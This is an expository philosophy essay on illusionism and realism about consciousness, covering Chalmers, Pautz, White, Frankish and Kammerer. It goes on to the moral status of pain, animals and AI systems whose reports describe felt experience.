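Chalmers's most promising answer is a view he calls realizationism, on which experience carries out the processes behind our reports of it. Someone could explain a computer program's output by listing the program's steps, without mentioning the chip that carried them out. Chalmers suggests that the functional processes in our brains may be like the program, and experience like the chip. Our reports would then be about the thing that produced them, so it would be no coincidence that they were correct.

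There is still some luck in our being right about experience, since something else might have carried out the same processes. Chalmers replies that this is true of most beliefs. A hologram might have made someone believe that there was a table in front of her, but it does not follow that when a real table causes her belief, she is right only by coincidence. He also mentions Hedda Hassel Mørch's view that feelings have their causal powers by nature. On a strong version of this view, only experience could do what it does in us.

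Dualists, panpsychists and some physicalists can all accept realizationism. Chalmers is attracted to it but concedes that nobody has worked out how experience could play this role. If physicists and neuroscientists can describe everything that happens without mentioning experience, it is hard to identify what experience contributes. The realist can reply that these scientists describe the steps but not what carries them out, a view close to Russellian monism.

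Pautz (2020), in *Consciousness and Coincidence*, doubts that luck is a problem for every kind of realist. Suppose pain is a state of carbon-based cells, and silicon creatures could run the same processes without having that state. On this view, our processes might have occurred without consciousness, so by Chalmers's reasoning it should seem lucky that ours come with it. But they come with it because we are made of carbon rather than silicon, which is not miraculous.

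He thinks there is a real puzzle only for people who accept all of these claims:

- experiences are distinct from the physical and functional states of the brain;
- experiences by their nature give us reasons, as a pain gives us a reason to want it to stop;
- nothing non-physical affects what happens in the physical world.

If a theory on which laws link brains to experiences is true, those laws might have made oranges taste like rotten flesh to us. We would still have eaten them eagerly and said that they tasted great, because our brains and bodies would have worked in the same way. The laws might even have given everyone only the feeling of lying in a lukewarm pool. Yet our experiences seem to give us reasons for what we actually say and do. Pautz asks what could explain such a good match.

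A dualist can explain why experiences fit so well with brain states by saying that feelings affect behaviour, if she gives up the claim that every physical event has a sufficient physical cause. An identity theorist avoids the problem because she thinks the taste of an orange is a brain state, so there are not two things to match. But according to Pautz, she has to give up the natural idea that some experiences are good or bad by nature. Saying that experiences are distinct from brain states but necessarily arise from them does not help, because it leaves the fit unexplained.

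The coincidence argument is therefore a serious objection to some forms of realism but does not show that illusionism is the only alternative.

### White's stalemate

Chalmers hoped that finding out why people think consciousness is hard to explain would help us understand consciousness itself. White (2021) argues in *The Hard Problem Isn’t Getting Any Easier* that it probably will not. People can explain why we talk about experience as we do whether they think it is non-physical, physical or nonexistent. Nobody can tell which explanation is correct in a particular case without already having a view about the hard problem.

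White uses this point against the debunking argument. If the evidence for a theory can be explained in another way, the theory may still be true, but we can't use that evidence to choose between the two explanations. In the haunted house example, the plumber showed that the pipes were making the noise. An illusionist who shows that a brain *could* produce talk of felt qualities without having any has shown less than the plumber did, because our brains might not produce it that way.

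White adds that realists have less to prove than strong illusionists. Realists need experience to play a part in only some reports, so they can allow that some beings, such as extraterrestrials or future AI systems, might report experiences without having any. Strong illusionists have to say that experience never plays a part. He also thinks realists have evidence besides what people say, including what they find when they reflect on their own experience. Illusionists would not count this as separate evidence, because they think the same mechanism produces both the reflection and the reports.

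White is sympathetic to Chalmers's argument from pain but expects it to end in a stalemate too. Illusionists can reply that felt qualities are so anomalous that even the obvious claim that people feel pain is probably mistaken.

None of the existing explanations of how people talk about experience rules out the others, but this could change. At present, illusionists cannot explain why red and green seem to differ in the way they do, and realizationists cannot explain how experience produces a report. If one side solved its problem and the other kept failing, the way people talk about experience would become evidence for the side that could explain it.

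### An illustration with numbers

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose a woman thinks realism has an 80% chance of being true and illusionism a 20% chance, which gives odds of four to one in favour of realism. She then learns that people find the existence of experience obvious. Suppose the probability of this finding is 0.99 if realism is true and also 0.99 if illusionism is true, because illusionists think human brains reliably produce this conviction.

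To work out the new odds, she multiplies the old odds by the ratio of the two probabilities:

new odds = 4 × (0.99 ÷ 0.99) = 4

The odds are still four to one in favor of realism. She can check this by imagining 1,000 cases. Realism is true in 800 of them, and people find experience obvious in 792 of those. Illusionism is true in the other 200, and people find experience obvious in 198 of those. Realism is therefore true in 792 of the 990 cases where people find experience obvious, which is 80%.

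The finding would change the odds only if one side explained it better than the other:

| Who explains the conviction better | Probability of the finding if realism is true | Probability of the finding if illusionism is true | New probability of realism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.99 | 0.99 | 80% |
| Realists | 0.99 | 0.50 | 89% |
| Illusionists | 0.50 | 0.99 | 67% |

Chalmers imagines a conversation in which an illusionist argues that realists' denials of illusionism confirm it, because her theory predicts that they will find it undeniable that they feel pain. But if realism predicts this conviction equally well, the conviction supports neither view. Likewise, if a person would feel just as sure that they feel pain whichever view were true, their own certainty is not evidence for either.

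### "The datum is that people feel pain"

Chalmers's imaginary realist agrees that her conviction is not evidence against illusionism, but says that her pain is. A finding about what people believe is compatible with illusionism, but the fact that someone has a felt pain is not, so that fact would have zero probability if illusionism were true. If the woman in the example could treat her felt pain as an established fact, all 200 of the illusionist cases would drop out, and she could be certain of realism.

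Illusionism implies that nobody has ever had a felt pain, so someone who is 99% sure that she has had one cannot consistently give illusionism more than a 1% chance. This doesn't settle whether she should be 99% sure. A realist will conclude that illusionism is almost certainly false. An illusionist will answer that she should be less sure, because she formed her estimate by introspection.

Frankish argues that theory can give us reason to revise any observation, including observations of our own minds. He treats what people say about their experience as data, but thinks the best explanation of those data may be that introspection is unreliable. An astronomer who sees a streak on a photographic plate has evidence of a comet, but the streak might be a scratch. On Frankish's view, felt pain, like the comet, is something we infer and might be wrong about.

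The realist thinks that she does not infer her pain from anything, and that it would be there whatever caused it. Most people will probably find this a more natural description of a toothache than the illusionist's. But the realist is assuming that introspection shows her the pain as it is, and an illusionist can say that there is only a representation of felt pain.

At the end of the conversation Chalmers imagines, the realist says that if illusionism were true, being her would be nothing like *this*. The illusionist replies that if "this" means how being her seems, then being her is nothing like this. If it means how being her really is, then being her is just like this, but that is not how it seems to her. Chalmers sides with the realist, but he admits that illusionists have the more interesting arguments and that neither side has a fully satisfactory answer to the charge that its view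 is absurd.

### What each side has to defend

Realists have to defend the premise that people sometimes feel pain in the sense that illusionists deny. To use everyone's certainty as evidence for it, they have to show that people would be less likely to be certain if illusionism were true. If they rely on acquaintance with experience, they have to explain how it could affect what a person thinks and says. If they say that experience produces our reports, they have to explain how, which Chalmers regards as the main task for realists.

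Illusionists have to defend the premise that our beliefs about experience can be explained without felt experience playing any part. A detailed account of the brain that never uses the word "experience" would not be enough, since a physicalist could say that some of the processes it describes are felt. Chalmers thinks illusionists also have to explain how having a mind without felt qualities could be like this, and that explaining why we judge and say what we do would not be enough. An illusionist can answer that nothing is left to explain once she has explained everything we judge and say about our experience, but the realist denies this.

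## Pain, value and moral status if illusionism is true

If no pain has ever had a felt hurtfulness, it can seem that no pain has ever been bad. Galen Strawson thinks this follows. He says that if illusionists are right, there is no suffering, despite disease, famine and torture, and "no one has ever really caused anyone any pain." Most people are more certain that torture is wrong than of any theory of the mind, so if Strawson is right about what follows, they have strong reason to reject illusionism.

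### Three claims that cannot all be true

A being has moral status if it matters in moral decisions for its own sake. On the usual view a dog has moral status and a cup does not, even if the cup's owner would be upset to lose it. In a 2019 interview, 80,000 Hours' *David Chalmers on the nature and ethics of consciousness*, Chalmers warned against holding these three claims together:

1. Moral status requires consciousness.
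2. Consciousness is entirely an illusion.
3. Some beings have moral status.

Each position in the debate gives up at least one of them:

| Position | Claim it gives up | What it puts in its place |
|---|---|---|
| Chalmers | Consciousness is entirely an illusion | Felt experience exists, and probably only beings capable of it matter |
| Kammerer | Moral status requires consciousness | Something else, such as having desires, makes a creature matter |
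| Frankish | Consciousness is entirely an illusion | Only felt qualities are illusory, and consciousness does not consist of them |
| Moral nihilism | Some beings have moral status | Nothing matters for its own sake |

Frankish's place in the table depends on his using "consciousness" broadly, to include states such as seeing and being in pain. If the word means felt experience, he accepts that consciousness is an illusion and denies that moral status requires it.

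In *Sentience and Moral Status*, Chalmers uses a version of the trolley problem to support the claim that moral status requires consciousness. A runaway trolley will kill either one conscious human or five zombies. Many people would save the human, which suggests that zombies matter much less, if at all. He then asks whether to save one conscious chicken or a whole planet of humanoid zombies. His own intuitions are unclear, but in practice he would save the zombies, because he might be wrong about them. Even a one-in-a-thousand chance that a zombie matters as much as a chicken would make it reasonable to save a thousand zombies instead of the chicken.

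Illusionists have a reason to distrust these judgements. If illusionism is true, people have no felt qualities either, so the human and the zombies on the tracks do not differ in the way Chalmers describes. Someone who would sacrifice the zombies must be imagining some other difference between them and us.

### Why pain is bad, according to Frankish

Frankish (2024), in *The Ethical Implications of Illusionism*, argues that pain is bad because of how it affects us, so illusionists can keep their ordinary attitude to it. A woman who has just broken her wrist, for example, senses that something is harming her body, and this seizes her attention and disrupts her thinking. She is anxious and helpless, and she desperately wants relief. On Frankish's account, the badness of her pain consists in reactions like these, and illusionists accept that these reactions are real.

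He also calls her pain intrinsically bad, meaning bad in itself and not only because of what it leads to, such as a sleepless night. He sees no reason why a state that consists of reactions could not be bad in this way. He compares illusionists with Hippocrates, who denied that epilepsy was a divine affliction but did not deny that people had seizures.

Kammerer, himself an illusionist, challenges this kind of reassurance with an imaginary case. Every night Piotr wakes for an hour in the worst pain imaginable, unable to move or speak. By morning the pain has left no trace in his mind. It still seems terrible, apparently because of how it feels, and an illusionist can agree that it would be terrible if it happened. Piotr has a zombie twin whose brain does exactly the same things each night without any felt pain. Kammerer accepts that the twin's condition is bad, but thinks it would be an "amazing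 coincidence" if it were exactly as bad as Piotr's, since Piotr's has an additional source of badness. If we are like the twin, our own pains may be less bad than we thought.

Frankish replies that we imagine the two cases differently. To imagine Piotr, we remember the worst pain we have had and suppose that his is like that or worse. If illusionism is true, the pain we remember was a complex pattern of reactions, and we have only added the idea that it had a felt quality. To imagine the twin, we list a few of his states, such as desires and judgements, and this incomplete picture naturally seems less bad. If we could imagine the twin's state in full, we would be imagining the same thing both times, so it would be no coincidence that the two were equally bad.

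Frankish then removes the reactions and keeps the felt pain. Piotr's heart is not racing, his attention is free, he does not want relief and he does not even believe he is in pain. In every respect except the felt quality, he is like someone lying in perfect comfort, yet he is supposed to be in agony. Frankish cannot imagine this, and he certainly does not find it worse than having all the reactions without the felt quality.

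This is a strong argument against anyone who thinks felt pain could exist without any reaction to it. Physicalists who believe in felt qualities can reply that the fear and the longing for relief are themselves felt, and that the awfulness of pain belongs to the whole state. They would then agree with Frankish about which states are bad, but deny that those states would be just as bad if nobody felt them.

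Frankish still has to say why these reactions are bad. He thinks creatures who can reflect on themselves come to believe that they are in a bad state, and that this belief is justified because it reliably accompanies the features that make the state bad. If those features are bad, this explains how we could know that pain is bad, but it does not explain why the features are bad. Realists can say that introspection shows them the badness directly, but Frankish thinks this amounts to admitting that they have no substantive answer.

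### Pain that people do not mind

Some people have pain without most of the usual reactions. Pain asymbolia is a rare condition that usually follows damage to the insula, a region folded deep within the side of the brain. People with it can recognise that a pinprick is painful and tell a sharp pain from a dull one, but they do not pull away, and some smile or laugh. The neurologist Marcelo Berthier and his colleagues described six such patients in 1988. The condition differs from congenital insensitivity to pain, in which people feel no physical pain.

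Suppose the woman with the broken wrist has pain asymbolia. She says it hurts, but she is calm and does not ask for relief. On Frankish's account, her pain is much less bad than an ordinary patient's, and perhaps not bad at all, because she lacks the reactions that would make it bad. This seems right. A doctor would still set the bone, since ignoring an injury leads to further harm, but would have little reason to hurry with painkillers.

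The case is a problem for anyone who thinks pain is bad because of the quality the woman still recognises when she calls the pain sharp. They have to say she is in a terrible state that does not trouble her. Most realists can avoid this by distinguishing the sensory side of pain, such as its location and sharpness, from its felt unpleasantness. They can say the woman has lost the unpleasantness, which is what made pain bad. Asymbolia is therefore good evidence that the badness of pain goes with distress, but it does not show whether distress has a felt quality.

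The philosopher Colin Klein suggests instead that Berthier's patients had stopped caring about harm to their bodies in general, since they also failed to react to threatening gestures. If so, their pain may be much like anyone else's, but they lack the concern that normally makes pain matter. This would count against the idea that pain is bad whatever the person's attitude to it. It would fit Frankish's account, and even better the view that pain is bad because people want it to stop.

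### Whether illusionists dismiss inner life

Katalin Balog thinks illusionists would have us give up our ideas of what experience is like and see ourselves as "unconscious, but very intelligent robots" without an inner life. She worries that people who saw themselves this way would have little reason to believe in their own worth or anyone else's.

Frankish answers that people should keep talking about how things feel. Such talk, he says, refers to what events mean to a person, which is very important and shows in her whole pattern of reactions to them. The brain represents this pattern as a set of simple qualities, much as a computer represents its workings as icons on a screen. The icons don't depict those workings literally, but most people would not want to replace them with typed commands.

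A realist can reply that our reasons for valuing something may depend on what we take it to be. A man who treasures a letter because he thinks his grandmother wrote it loses that reason when he learns that a neighbour forged it, even though the words are the same. Similarly, someone who comforts a grieving friend because of how the grief feels may have lost that reason if the grief has no felt quality.

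Frankish would say grief is more like epilepsy. A family who believed seizures were divine still cared about the seizures, and had as much reason to help after changing their minds about the cause. Which comparison is better depends on whether we care about the felt quality of a friend's grief or about the grief itself, which we happen to think of as felt. In practice we seem to care about the grief itself. If a philosopher told the woman that her friend's sobbing and despair had no felt quality, she would not stop trying to help. The realist can object that she would keep helping only because she would not believe the philosopher.

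### Kammerer's ethics without sentience

Kammerer does not think illusionists can leave ethics as it was. In *Ethics without sentience*, he uses "sentience" for the capacity to have felt experiences, which many philosophers, animal welfare bodies and scientists treat as the mark of a creature that matters. He compares the role of sentience in ethics with that of God's will, which people agreed they had to obey while disagreeing about what it was and who could know it. In both cases, a moral question about what to do turns into a question that looks factual but is just as hard to settle.

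Kammerer's argument is for anyone who thinks the mind is wholly material. Strong illusionists can reach his conclusion quickly, since phenomenal consciousness cannot make a creature matter if it does not exist. Materialists who believe in phenomenal consciousness have to accept that it is not what it seems, and he thinks this causes them two problems.

One problem with basing moral status on phenomenal consciousness is that it may be indeterminate which creatures have it. Kammerer draws on the philosopher Jonathan Birch, whose *Materialism and the Moral Status of Animals* deals with a similar question. Suppose researchers identify the brain process that occurs whenever people report a felt pain. An octopus will have something that resembles this process in some ways and not in others. "Phenomenal consciousness" could refer to at least two things, the pattern of processing and the particular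 kind of neural activity that carries it out in humans. The octopus might share the pattern but not the neural activity. For a materialist, there is no further felt ingredient that would settle the matter, so we would have to decide how to use the words. It would be strange if that decision determined whether it is wrong to hurt an octopus.

The other problem concerns our reasons for thinking that pain is bad. We are unusually sure of this because the badness seems obvious whenever we attend to a pain. But if introspection misrepresents pain, we should be more suspicious of what it seems to show about pain's value. Our belief that felt pain is bad would then be no more secure than other moral beliefs, which can be wrong even when widely held. Kammerer points out, for example, that most ancient Greeks seem to have seen nothing intrinsically wrong with slavery.

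He suggests that ethics could rest on desires instead. When an animal is in pain, it usually wants the pain to stop, sometimes intensely, and the pain is bad because this desire goes unsatisfied. We can define a desire by what it does, so we need not rely on introspection to decide which creatures have desires or why they matter. Philosophers who are not illusionists have proposed similar views. The Global Priorities Institute's *Mind and Value Research Agenda* mentions several who base moral standing on desires or agency.

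### What realists can say to Kammerer

Dualists can avoid both of Kammerer's problems by saying that there is always a fact about whether an octopus feels pain, even if nobody can discover it, and that introspection shows us pain as it is. Kammerer accepts that they can, but thinks the success of materialism gives us good reason to reject dualism.

Physicalists who believe in felt qualities can instead accept that moral status has blurred edges, just as there is no exact moment when a child becomes an adult. Countries still set a voting age, and a creature on the borderline of consciousness could have a borderline moral claim on us. Kammerer thinks this would make some moral decisions unacceptably arbitrary, but he admits that fully defending this premise would take more argument than he gives.

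A physicalist can say that introspection is wrong about whether pain is physical but right about whether it is bad. Kammerer replies that the physicalist would need some reason to trust introspection about one and not the other. The physicalist has such a reason, because people's judgement that pain is bad agrees with how hard they work to avoid it, whereas nothing outside introspection suggests that pain is non-physical. But avoidance is also evidence for the views that pain is bad because of our reactions or our desires, so it does not show that pain is bad because of its felt quality.

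Realists can also ask why it should matter whether a being gets what it wants if it feels nothing. Chalmers has a strong intuition that a conscious creature with goals matters, even if it never feels pleasure or pain, but no such intuition about a zombie with the same goals. He suggests that things can be truly meaningful only to a conscious being. This argument again relies on intuitions about zombies, which an illusionist will distrust for the reasons Frankish gives.

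It is also hard in practice to decide which desires count. Neuroscientists distinguish wanting something from liking it, and argue that each can occur without the other. A man with an addiction may want a drug badly without enjoying it, and it is far from clear that giving it to him makes his life better. Kammerer expects different desires to matter to different degrees. The scale runs from very basic ways of valuing things, which some biologists attribute even to bacteria, to the way a person can care about something, wanting it to thrive and wanting to go on wanting this.

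That scale raises a doubt about whether desires are as determinate as he says. Whether a bacterium that swims towards sugar wants the sugar depends on how we define "want." Kammerer could reply that any clear definition gives an answer for every creature. But we would still have to choose the definition, and he objected to letting such a choice decide which creatures are phenomenally conscious. His proposal is therefore more persuasive as an account of why pain matters in creatures that plainly have desires than as a way of avoiding hard cases. Leonard Dung has defended the moral importance of sentience against both of Kammerer's arguments, and Kammerer replies that they still threaten it.

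### Which animals matter

People who think that felt experience gives animals their moral status have to work out which animals have such experience. Frankish argues that this is hopeless if felt qualities are irreducibly private, because scientists could study an animal's brain and behaviour without ever finding out which physical states come with a feeling. Evolution could not have matched our moral instincts to private feelings either, because only the physical signs of those feelings could have influenced it. He compares this to an economy in which the real value of goods is an essence that nobody can detect.

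Realists can answer that scientists have found hidden causes before. Nicholas Shea and Tim Bayne suggest looking for a single property that explains why the usual signs of consciousness occur together, as doctors look for the disease behind a set of symptoms. Frankish replies that this method would identify another physical or functional property and leave open whether any private feeling came with it. His reply is effective against dualists, but physicalists can accept Shea and Bayne's method because they think the feeling would be nothing more than some such property.

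Frankish would replace the question of whether an animal is conscious with a question about how it responds to the world. For a fish with a hook in its mouth, researchers could ask whether the injury holds its attention, whether it stops feeding, how much it will give up to avoid being hooked again, and whether painkillers change any of this. Answers to many such questions, along with detailed information about the nervous system, would make up a profile of the animal's experiences. Frankish imagines placing every species in a "consciousness space" by its profile. People would then ask whether they should care about a fish and also how, given what it is sensitive to and how it reacts.

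On this view, there need not be a first conscious animal in evolution or a moment when a developing animal begins to matter morally. Frankish thinks realists must accept such a boundary. That is true of realists who think a creature either has a private inner world or does not, but not of physicalists who allow borderline cases. Many of them could also agree with Chalmers that consciousness varies along several dimensions.

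In the 80,000 Hours interview, Chalmers argued that illusionists should be more radical about animals. Strictly speaking, they think no animal has felt experiences. If what matters is the illusion of having them, many animals may not matter, because they may not be able to introspect in the way the illusion requires. Frankish answers that a dog's pain is bad because of how the dog reacts to its injury, not because of any illusion, so it is bad whether or not the dog has beliefs about its own mind. Reflection can make pain worse, as when a person worries about what it means, but it can also provide comfort that a dog cannot have.

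Realists also disagree about which capacities matter. Chalmers imagines "Vulcans," conscious beings who perceive, think and pursue goals but never feel pleasure or pain. He thinks it would be monstrous to kill one to save an hour's travel. Smithies argues in *Hedonic Consciousness and Moral Status* that moral status requires some capacity for pleasure or displeasure, and that we cannot deny it to zombies without denying it to Vulcans too. The dispute makes little practical difference for animals if, as Chalmers expects, nearly all conscious animals can feel pain.

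None of these views determines exactly how much a fish's pain should count compared with a human's. Frankish says that research can describe an animal's experiences but cannot decide how to weigh its welfare against ours. Kammerer's approach leaves the same judgement to make about an animal's desires. Illusionists can offer questions that biologists know how to investigate, which is an advantage over a theory on which the morally important facts are private, but physicalist realists can ask most of the same questions.

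### Machines that report experience

A chatbot that says it is sad has learned from human writing about sadness, so illusionists and realists can agree that its words alone prove little. *Building Conscious AI*, an essay that argues from illusionism, recommends asking whether a system has the kind of mechanism that makes people believe they have felt experiences, which researchers have not yet established for language models. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, re-examined experiments that seemed to show models detecting changes to their own internal states. In their version, four models often mistook a misleading prompt for direct interference with their internal activity, which suggests that they were detecting only that something was unusual. Even a machine with the right mechanism would not matter morally for that reason alone. On Frankish's view it would also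 need something like the reactions that make pain bad, and on Kammerer's suggestion it would need desires. Those who think that felt experience is what matters face a wider range of possibilities. Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, built a statistical model to estimate how likely a system is to be capable of consciousness. Its estimates for current language models ranged from below 1% to about 80%, depending on the user's preferred theory of consciousness and reading of the evidence, and they warn against treating this range as a measured probability.
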